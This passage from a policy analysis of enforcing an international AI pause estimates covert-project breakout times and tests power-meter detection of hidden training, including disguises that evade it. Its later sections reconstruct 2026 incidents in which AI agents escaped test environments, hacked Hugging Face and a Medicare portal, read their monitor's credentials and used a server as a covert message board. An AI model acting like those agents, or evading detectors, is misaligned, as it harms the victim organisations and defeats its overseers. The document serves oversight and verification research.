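| 200,000 | 0.1% | 27 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 14 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.75% | 6.5 |
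| 2,800,000 | 1.4% | 4 |

At the supplement's median, the project would finish in about 2036 or 2037, during the planned pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that inspectors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a project using the other 1.5 per cent would still need more than a decade. Under the rule above, that project would need about four years. The fuller model may include obstacles that the rule omits, but "more than a decade" seems a safer estimate for a project with 0.25 per cent of the chips than for one with 1.5 per cent.

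Chip smuggling offers a partial check on whether even 1.4 per cent is a high enough upper limit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents for the leading chip designers' total output. The median estimate would be 3.3 per cent of that total, and the chips in indictments and press investigations alone would be about 1.5 per cent.

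That comparison is somewhat unfair to Plan A. Smugglers got those chips past customs officers and export lawyers over several years, when there were no inspectors in the factories and the Chinese government had not agreed to declare its stock. They also left enough evidence for indictments, whereas the supplement counts only the chips China could hide without being clearly caught. Nobody has shown that the smuggled chips ended up in one project. Still, the smuggling shows that hundreds of thousands of chips can get through while a government is trying to stop them. If enforcement under a deal were only moderately competent, a covert project might have several times as many chips as the scenario assumes.

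Aging hardware helps the enforcer. The Institute for Progress notes that developers have used earlier generations of AI chips for frontier training for roughly four years, and one critic of the scenario thinks that most chips break after about five years of use. A project that needs 14 years would have to replace its hardware more than once while inspectors track every new chip from the factory. If it cannot, a project on the slower estimates in the table may never finish, though the four-year estimate would be nearly unaffected.

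### What leaks, and what someone might invent

All these estimates assume the hidden project gets algorithms gradually. Plan A tries to control this by letting AI improve mainly through more chips, while holding back new algorithms. Because ideas spread to covert projects and chips don't, relying less on new ideas leaves less to leak. The publication rule works against this, because a covert team can read the same papers as everyone else. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asks what would stop the team from developing forbidden algorithms itself. The only obvious obstacle is that it would have few chips for experiments.

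How much that matters depends on whether progress in algorithms needs large computers. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement on a discussion forum predicts that researchers will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which limits on data centres would achieve little. Another replies that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Neither comment includes data, and the answer affects breakout time more than anything else in this section.

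A calculation about the human brain makes the first view less far-fetched. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, as a critic of the plan assumes, then one H100 matches one brain, and 1.5 million H100s match the brains of a large city's population. On that assumption, the covert project already has enough hardware and lacks only the algorithm, but nobody knows how long finding it would take.

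In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the model responds that sudden leaps in design which work with far less computing than the frontier uses have been rare. He would worry more if something in Plan A greatly increased the effort going into such discoveries. The plan itself might do that, because it puts up to billions of AI systems with the ability of top human experts to work on scientific problems in the 2030s. They work under close supervision, and mostly on making AI safe, but so much talent would probably still affect the rate of surprising ideas. The risk also grows with the length of the pause. If such a leap had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance over ten years would be 18 per cent.

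A figure in the same thread shows how much leaks matter. According to one reader, the fictional developer in *AI 2027*, the group's previous scenario, used 4 × 10^28 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation to produce Agent-5, its superhuman AI. Half a million H100s would need 8.5 years for that, close to the long estimates in the covert branch. If leaks gave their operators algorithms that improved threefold every year, and they timed the run as described above, they would finish in less than three years.

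### How far AI has come when the limits begin

Having few chips multiplies the time a project needs to finish its remaining work. In the covert branch, a hidden project moves about 14 times more slowly than an open one. If the limits begin a year before superintelligence would have arrived, the hidden project needs about 14 years. If they begin three months before, it needs about three and a half years, and if they begin one month before, about 14 months. With 1.5 million chips, that last month of open work would take about six and a half months in secret, so a court that asked for three months would use up nearly half of the breakout time.

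The AI Futures Project makes the same point without calculations in *Additional research for Plan A*, which says covert projects become much more worrying if the plan starts once AI can already automate coding. The scenario starts a year before that. The group thinks this leaves a good margin, though an earlier start would leave a better one. In principle, MIRI's draft aims for an even earlier start, because Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI systems can automate AI research. They cite independent forecasters whose median dates for that step range from 2028 to 2033.

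Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next-closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time to reach the 2025 frontier, and they admit that the time from there to superintelligence is unclear. A covert project in a third country would have to catch up to that frontier and then advance to superintelligence, with fewer chips than China could hide.

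### When AI does the research

The "one year of open work" used so far is an assumption, and estimates of how long an intelligence explosion would take vary widely. In the fast branch of *A 2032 takeoff story*, a fictional scenario, AI systems go from superhuman coding to fully automated AI research in a month and reach superintelligence within a few more months. Astral Codex Ten describes a year or two between a fairly normal world and one that a superintelligence controls. Scher and colleagues consider anything from months to a few years possible. None of these figures is a measurement, because no developer has yet been through the whole process.

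The argument for a slower pace is that fast thinking doesn't speed up some parts of research. In the comments on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, one reader points out that current language models learn difficult new skills mainly through further training rather than by reading notes. An AI might produce ideas a hundred times faster than a person, but if it has to wait for the next training run to master an unfamiliar skill, that wait limits how fast its research can progress. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the computer science result that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole.

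Another commenter doubts that this gives much protection, because present systems may already be good enough at technical work to design a successor without the handicap. A shortage of chips could also slow a project, since researchers need them to test ideas. An AI with a thousand good ideas and enough chips to test ten would have to wait to test the rest. If the shortage is severe enough, better software alone would never set off an intelligence explosion. That would help enforcers in the short run, but it would also mean that adding chips removes the limit, which is a problem for Plan A.

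### Dry tinder

Covert projects are slow because they have few chips. A government would not be short of chips if it broke the deal openly or secretly redirected the data centres it is allowed to have. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, compares the permitted chips to dry tinder stored in a city that has just stopped a fire at its gates.

A forbidden project could use chips that already exist. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, these companies have an average of 2.8 million each. A company with that many chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a day and 10^28 in a little over three months, if it could link them all in a single run. Most of the chips are probably spread across too many sites and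 customers for that, but a government in a hurry could use a large part of them.

Under Plan A, the stock of chips grows by a factor of roughly 100 from 2030 to 2033, and by another 100 by 2040. Using the fivefold rule, Davidson calculates that an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster). This is the same effect as Gan's shrinking window, but much stronger. With his rule for research speed, the year would shrink only to five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040.

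A stockpile of forbidden algorithms makes the problem worse. In the scenario, companies may keep studying new algorithms, and a joint consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that leaves the deal can start using all the forbidden ones at once. The number of countries and companies able to do this also grows during the 2030s.

A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a year of research can't fit into a day, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips are available. The fivefold rule partly accounts for such bottlenecks, since under it ten times the chips give less than ten times the speed. But it sets no minimum time, so it implies that any project could finish in a minute with enough chips. The following table, calculated for this reference, adds a minimum by assuming that some share of the original year has to happen at its normal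 pace.

| Share of the year that chips can't speed up | Length in 2033 (25 times faster) | Length in 2040 (600 times faster) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 days | 15 hours |
| 1% | 18 days | 4 days |
| 5% | 32 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 37 days |

Even a small share of slow work makes a large difference by 2040, because 15 hours leaves no time for a human decision and 19 days allows a hurried one. If a system took four days to detect the violation, three to confirm it and two to shut down the data centres, a council or a judge would have ten of those 19 days to decide. The reader's objection is strong against the figure of "a single day", but it does much less to defend checks that take months.

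Plan A tries to counter this danger with a threat of destruction. It places American data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres are placed in Canada on the same terms. If either country detects cheating, it withholds the messages and destroys the other's machines. Forethought objects that if detection takes several days, the intelligence explosion may already be over, or the cheat may have copied its models elsewhere before the missiles land. The cheat could also have disabled the shut-off mechanism in advance and sent troops to guard the buildings. Once Europe catches up, its data centres might be partly within China's reach and partly within the United States' reach, so each country would have to trust the other to destroy the ones it could reach.

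Davidson worries most about the decision whether to retaliate. If the Americans cheat, China can destroy their data centres and lose its own in return, or it can keep its data centres and join the race. Destroying the American data centres doesn't help China win, because the Americans are ahead and have saved their work. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, or the Americans could quickly rebuild. By the mid-2030s, that would be most of the physical economy. A government that is unsure and deliberates for a few days may end up not retaliating by default.

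His possible fix, as the stock of chips grows, is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human sign-off when they detect a violation. This nearly eliminates the decision delay, but it also removes every form of prior approval. In the terms of the earlier worked example, both *h* and *W* are now enormous, since a false alarm could cost two countries most of their economies. It seems better to avoid this position than to work out how long a review should take once in it.

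One way to avoid it is to freeze the chips and let AI improve slowly through software. Davidson leans towards this, at least at first. Governments can build more chips later if they want them, but if they build too many, they would have to destroy very valuable hardware. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a similar version worth studying and easier to enforce. But because software leaks, a covert project would get better algorithms for the few chips it has. A freeze on chips would therefore shorten the time a covert project takes, while lengthening the time an open breakout takes. Plan A does the reverse. Better secrecy, and algorithms that work only on very large clusters, could limit the leaks.

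How much this matters depends on what one expects to happen without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an ordinary intelligence explosion has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster can't do much more harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 per cent, the extra chips could create the danger the deal was supposed to remove. He is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but unsure which version is safer.

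### The clock of an escaped system

The deadline for stopping an AI system that escapes depends on how long the escape takes, how many computers the system can use afterwards, and what it can already do with them.

The first of these is the easiest to control. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, secure data centres have outgoing connections so slow that copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices at the door. The estimate of decades is plausible, since a one-terabyte file takes about 25 years to send at 10 kilobits per second, compared with a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. The slow connection gives the enforcer time to act on an alarm before the escape, while that is still fairly easy.

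Afterwards, the time enforcers have depends heavily on whether the system needs to become more capable before it can do serious harm. If it does, it faces the same shortage of chips as a covert project. By the fivefold rule, research on 10,000 hijacked chips would go about 15 times more slowly than on the 500,000 in Plan A's covert branch. Enforcers might then have years, provided the system was not already close to superintelligence and could not take over many more machines. If the system can already do serious harm, for instance by attacking computer networks, enforcers could have only hours, and the number of chips would not help predict how long.

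People can also start this clock on purpose. Forethought expects a government that cheats to copy its models and algorithms out of the data centre continually, so that it still has them after the building is destroyed. Even if the enforcer carried out the shutdown on time, it would still have to find the model. If an AI instead escapes against its owners' wishes, Plan A proposes preparing to trade with it rather than treating it purely as an enemy. That may gain time if the system values what people can offer. But someone would need the authority to make the offer, and if a council has to approve the terms first, that may take longer than the system is willing to wait.

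## Tests of how soon hidden computing is noticed

How soon anyone notices a violation depends mainly on whether inspectors already know about the building. Inspectors can install instruments in a declared data centre, and researchers have begun to estimate how quickly these would raise an alarm. Researchers have also discussed whether anyone could find an undeclared site, like the furniture importer's warehouse, but they have published almost nothing on how long that would take.

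### A power meter at a declared data centre

When many chips train a model together, their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second, because they draw less power while exchanging results than while computing. Answering users' requests with a finished model, known as inference, has no such steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this difference to look for training at a data centre that claims to be running inference. Its detector reads the inspectors' own power meter and follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The method comes from sonar and searches for gravitational waves.

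The detector examines five minutes of readings at a time, and its threshold is set so that it flags 1 per cent of innocent windows. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of the windows that contained it. A simpler test that looks for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately, as it can in real training runs. The meter need only take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

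All these results come from simulated data. Published measurements of real facilities support the training half of the simulation, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real power traces. They cite two experiments that used sensors much closer to the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on a chip's power cables and separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own counters and reached 98.2 per cent, but when they disguised the workloads, accuracy on the hardest ones fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test an outside meter on real training across many chips, but don't yet have the equipment.

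### How weak evidence adds up

An operator who knows how the detector works can try to disguise a run. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise at 46 settings. At 43 of those settings, the detector still caught the training in at least 95 per cent of windows. The most effective disguise they found hid the training in 73 per cent of windows.

But a large training run lasts for weeks or months, and each day contains 288 five-minute windows. An innocent data centre would trip the detector in about three of them, while a disguised run that the detector catches in only 8 per cent of windows would trip it in about 23. One suspicious window is weak evidence, but 23 in a day are extremely unlikely to be chance.

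Kimpson and colleagues use a more flexible version of this reasoning, which lets inspectors stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. Each window gets a p-value, *p*, which is roughly the share of innocent windows that look at least as suspicious. They turn it into a multiplier,

e = 1/(2√p),

and multiply together the results of all the windows so far. A window with *p* = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a typical innocent window, with *p* = 0.5, multiplies it by 0.71. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with *p* = 0.01 are enough, so an undisguised run could set off the alarm in about 25 minutes. At an innocent site the multipliers average 1. If the windows are independent, the total then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the inspectors watch.

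Against the most effective disguise, this test flagged 44 per cent of 200 simulated runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. For 25 of the 200, the evidence did not grow on average, so the test would not flag them however long it ran. Some runs set off the detector in 2 per cent of windows or fewer, close to the rate for an innocent site. In principle, inspectors could count windows for a month and find about 173 suspicious ones instead of the 86 expected at a normal rate of 1 per cent. But that would be convincing only if they were sure the site's normal rate was 1 per cent and not 2, which would be hard to establish at a real data centre.

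In an experiment with a small language model, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93 per cent, or by 81 per cent after careful tuning. If the 93 per cent figure held for large models, a project that would have taken 292 days would take about 560. Inspectors might detect the project a day or more later, but the breakout time would be about nine months longer. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large at that scale.

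### False alarms at a thousand sites

If inspectors metered 1,000 innocent data centres and treated every suspicious window as an alarm, they would get 2,880 false alarms a day. The combined test is much stricter, but its running total shrinks while a site behaves normally, so inspectors would have to restart it regularly to catch a run that begins later. If they restarted it every day, they could expect up to one false alarm a day across all the sites, or 365 a year. The simulated rate was roughly consistent with this, at three false alarms in 2,000 innocent days.

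If one data centre a year starts a forbidden run and the test catches it, only one alarm in 366 is real. An enforcer who cut the power after every alarm would black out 365 lawful data centres to stop one project. If the response were a missile strike, the first false alarm could start a war. Under the earlier formula for review length, with a hazard of 0.01 a week and *L/W* = 10, an alarm this unreliable justifies about eight weeks of review, compared with 2.3 weeks for a report that is as likely to be true as false.

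Inspectors can improve these odds by waiting longer. Raising the alarm threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 would cut false alarms to about four a year, and roughly one alarm in five would be real. Because the evidence multiplies, a run that would have set off the original alarm after six hours would set off the stricter one after about ten. The extra four hours are worth waiting when the response may involve force, unless the whole breakout takes less than a day, as in Davidson's estimate for 2040.

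More data can't remove every false alarm. The detector responds to any steady cycle of about the right speed. Large batches of inference might produce one, and Kimpson and colleagues measured another in the power-management system of a real chip. If such a cycle continues, longer monitoring makes an innocent site look more suspicious. The detector also can't tell how large a training run is, which matters because many agreements would allow some training.

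### Counting the chips

Meters cannot help find computing in undeclared buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide chip control into three tasks: preventing misuse of supervised chips, bringing new chips under supervision, and finding those already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous model.

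Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

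A million chips would be twice the stock of Plan A's covert project. Under the fivefold rule, such a project would need about eight and a half years to do one year of open work. The limit may also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Epoch has located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

If governments reliably track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. They could do much of that search while countries are still negotiating. Searching early would use none of the time budget and would show how large a hidden project the agreement had to withstand.

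### Finding the building

A site with fewer chips draws less power and needs less cooling, so it looks more like an ordinary building. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment. The counts of data centres come from earlier estimates by Pilz and Heim and are probably too low, at least for the larger sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Data centres at least this large | Prospects of finding the site |
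|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 100 MW | not estimated | Good, and difficult to hide deliberately |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly good, chiefly by satellite, but poorer if someone hides it |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | between 1,325 and 30,000 | Much poorer, because its cooling resembles that of a hotel or hospital |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Very poor from outside, with no distinctive appearance or power use |

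These assessments are close to those of Scher and colleagues, but Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about deliberate hiding and cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The boundary near 10,000 chips depends heavily on one test. Joshua Clymer wrote software that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the real boundary could be between roughly 3,000 and 10,000 chips. Recognising a data centre also doesn't show that it is breaking the rules. Electricity records have a similar problem, since a steady load of 10 megawatts could come from a paper mill, a hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States.

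With 3,000 chips, the importer's warehouse would draw about three megawatts. Software like Clymer's might well miss it. That much electricity would be strange for a furniture business but normal for a large cold store, so somebody would have to compare the bill with the company's stated trade. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how long any of these methods would take. At this size, the first credible sign may well come from a person, as it did when the technician walked in.

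### People who might talk

A project could also train a model across many small sites connected by the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. Governments would find and start tracking most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for a covert network. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and any of the technicians visiting them might report it. Evidence found at one site might also lead inspectors to the others.

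MIRI has since changed its draft so that sites with a large amount of chip memory must also register. In its simulations, this nearly doubles the cost of a covert network and forces it to use five times as many sites. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to larger networks than anyone has tried. They cover the cost and efficiency of training, but the claim about secrecy is an expert judgement that gives no detection times.

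How soon someone reports a violation probably depends on how many people know about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each insider had a 0.1 per cent chance per month of reporting a violation, a figure invented for this example, the first report would take on average about three and a half months with 287 insiders, about three and a half weeks with 1,254, and nearly three years with 30.

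If AI systems take over more of the engineering, a covert project may need far fewer people, which would weaken this source of warning. Baker and colleagues expect that some human managers and maintenance staff could remain. The project would also choose its staff for loyalty, which would make the average wait longer than the example suggests.

### What works now

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement on large-scale AI. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these fairly quickly, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around all three until engineers have developed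 and tested them further. If the chips' own security features proved inadequate, governments might have to replace millions of chips. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort had begun when the report was published in July 2025, it would finish about a year after the deal in Plan A. They give only a "maybe" to whether states could detect and respond to computing emergencies, which would presumably include an escaped AI system, after the same five years. These are expert judgements, and the teams overlap. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, and Mauricio Baker, who led one of them, also worked on the power-meter study.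 The agreement among the three studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were independent.

Intelligence agencies may already do better than any of these methods. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But agencies don't publish how often they succeed, and outsiders can't count the projects that agencies missed. Harack and colleagues think that spying and satellites can reveal in broad terms how another country is investing in computing, but not reliably what its computers are doing. When governments decide how long a court may take, they should probably assume that detection is no faster than public evidence suggests, and not rely on an earlier tip from an agency.

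Better meters will also save less time than their speed suggests. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will attack the part of the system least likely to catch him. If a meter can expose most runs at a declared data centre within a day, a cheat has more reason to use an undeclared one, which might take months to find. An enforcer who plans only for detection within a day will probably give the court too much time.

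### From an alarm to proof

How much inspectors must prove depends on the rule. If they enter the warehouse and find 3,000 undeclared chips, far above the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored sites, a court doesn't need to know what the chips were computing. Baker and colleagues likewise say that limits on owning chips are simpler to verify than limits on using them. One visit may therefore be enough to confirm a violation at a hidden site, if the inspectors can get in. Until they do, a satellite image or the technician's story can justify an inspection but doesn't prove a violation.

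At a declared data centre, everyone agrees that the chips are there, and the dispute is about what they are doing. A power alarm would give a court good reason to order the operator to hand over records or admit inspectors. It might also justify a short pause, but a court should require more evidence before punishing the operator or letting anyone destroy equipment, because lawful work can produce the same signal.

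Inspectors could then check the operator's records by rerunning a random sample of the work on computers they trust. A mismatch would be much stronger evidence in court than a pattern in the electricity supply. This method still needs tests to detect faked records. A court might eventually accept secure, signed logs that chips keep of their own work, without requiring a visit, but both sides would first have to trust the hardware.

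When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, inspectors would demand that some or all of the suspect's clusters be switched off during the investigation. An operator could stall at each step. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, and an AI agreement could adopt the same rule. A court could then act on the refusal without waiting for proof of what the chips had done.

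A government that cannot show secret intelligence to a court or council can still tell inspectors which warehouse to visit. The chips they find there would be evidence that everyone could examine, and the source could remain secret.

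## How long responses took in the AI incidents of 2026

Inspectors who catch a suspicious signal still have to work out what it means and get somebody to act. Simulations can't show how long that takes, but some incidents in 2026 provide real examples. AI developers lost control of their own AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer. The agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. None of these incidents involved a forbidden project, but people still had to notice the problem, understand it and stop it.

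The table gives Australian dates for the Medicare case and UTC dates for the Hugging Face attack.

| Step | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal | Anthropic's test breaches | OpenAI training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 8 (agents online), July 11 (intrusion) | June 19 | April onwards | September 20 |
| First sign | Late May and June 27 (earlier misbehaviour), July 19 (alert that led to the halt) | By August 12 | – | Within minutes (alleged) |
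| Attribution | July 20 | By August 12 | – | Never in doubt |
| Halt | July 19 (begun), July 29 (last copy) | September 15 (portal offline) | – | About two hours later (alleged) |
| Notice | By July 16 (Hugging Face to police), July 20 (OpenAI to Hugging Face) | September 10 | – | – |
| Publication | July 16 (attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | September 24 | July 30 | By September 25 |

The Anthropic dates come from *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). If the first breach happened in April, at least 13 weeks passed before publication. Those two dates alone don't show how long Anthropic took to notice the breach or how long it then took to tell anyone.

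### Eight weeks of warnings

In July, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could hack, with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between July 11 and 13 while trying to solve the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders long before OpenAI did. The activity on its systems lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. These figures suggest that detection took less than a day. But Hugging Face could only remove the agents from its own machines. It had reported the attack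 to law enforcement but still didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. The halt came almost 12 days after the agents first accessed the internet on July 8. The response to the alert took only 2 per cent of that time.

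OpenAI had earlier warnings, so this was not simply a failure of detection. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using an internal server as an improvised message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator rights on that kind of server, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents' activity made the server fail on July 4. Staff took it offline the next day, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7. The agents were on the internet just after midnight. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or see why it mattered.

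Staff made a judgement on June 27 that turned out badly, and more than three weeks passed before the halt. No court or committee caused this delay. A second opinion that day might have taken a few hours and prevented the attack, although a second reviewer might also have missed the danger. A rule can require approval to let a suspicious run continue, although people usually think of checks as obstacles to stopping a project. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a run.

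The two companies quickly attributed the attack once they compared evidence. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. Sharing evidence with the victim shortened the confirmation delay in this case, although a duty to disclose evidence usually adds to the decision delay.

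The shutdown continued until July 29, ten days after the alert. OpenAI recorded all work with that family of models as shut down by July 23, and stopped training and using the main research model on July 25. On July 29, it shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI was looking for its own model on its own computers, so an inspector in somebody else's data centre would probably need longer to be sure that nothing was still running.

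The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If OpenAI had received an alert at the start of that period and reacted as it did on July 19, it would have begun the halt about seven hours before the agents gained that access. Any delay in noticing the attack, and any hearing before the halt, would have had to fit into those seven hours.

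### Eighty-three days to an email

On June 19 (June 18 in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The company notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, 83 days after the breach. Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November show what happened during those 83 days, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* presents them in chronological order.

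| Interval | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Detection |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | Checking facts, and possibly reluctance to report |
| Email to first reading | About 35 hours | An inbox that staff checked once a day |
| First reading to confirmed vulnerability | 4 days | Confirmation, over a weekend |
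| Confirmation to portal offline | Less than a day | Decision and execution |

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of past agent runs. Government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have found out without the company's email.

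The 29 days after that are harder to classify. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon gave the same reason at the hearing, but also said the company should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability within four days of reading the email, which suggests checking the facts didn't need a month. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the email told the agency what to look for, while OpenAI was searching for incidents at many organisations at once. Still, a warning in August would have let both investigate at the same time.

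OpenAI further delayed the response by sending the warning to a public address for cybersecurity tips, where nobody opened it until the following afternoon, a Friday. Staff began testing the claim on Monday. An agency that wants to act on reports of covert training runs probably needs staff to read them at weekends.

Approval took very little time. On September 15, Services Australia's executives discussed the consequences of taking the portal offline, agreed to do it, and had it down by 6 p.m. The minister responsible met the agency about the breach on September 18, and the prime minister's office heard about it the next day. Acting before political oversight worked because the agency was closing its own statistics page, which it could easily restore.

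The government was also slow to tell the public. On September 18, the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach six days later and criticised OpenAI's delay. A duty to publish would therefore need to apply to the authorities as well as the developer.

### Minutes to notice, two hours to stop

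OpenAI seems to have responded faster after July. On September 20, an agent in a training run escaped its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California has since sued the company, and according to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested these claims.

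If they are right, OpenAI cut the time to detection from days to minutes, and human review became the longest step. Two hours is short for a human decision, but the review could prevent only a mistaken pause. Pausing a training run for an evening wastes some computing time, and the developer can restart it. When a false alarm does so little harm, the earlier formula for review length would usually favour stopping the run at once and reviewing it afterwards.

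A larger pause came within five days. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to the summer's incidents instead, so the five days may not measure the response to this one event. OpenAI could make the decision itself, without having to persuade a rival, a judge or a foreign government.

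### The incidents that somebody found

These timelines cover only incidents that somebody noticed, so they probably make detection look faster than it is. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further cases critical but took months to discover or disclose them. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), outside researchers found others before OpenAI had made them public, including attacks on an American data site and the University of New Mexico. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that by September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

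California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, suggests how incomplete the public record may be. The state says OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but admitted more than 80 to investigators. These were not necessarily all successful attacks. California also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is cooperating with the state and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. If the accusation about employees is true, there is less reason to expect insiders to report a covert training run quickly.

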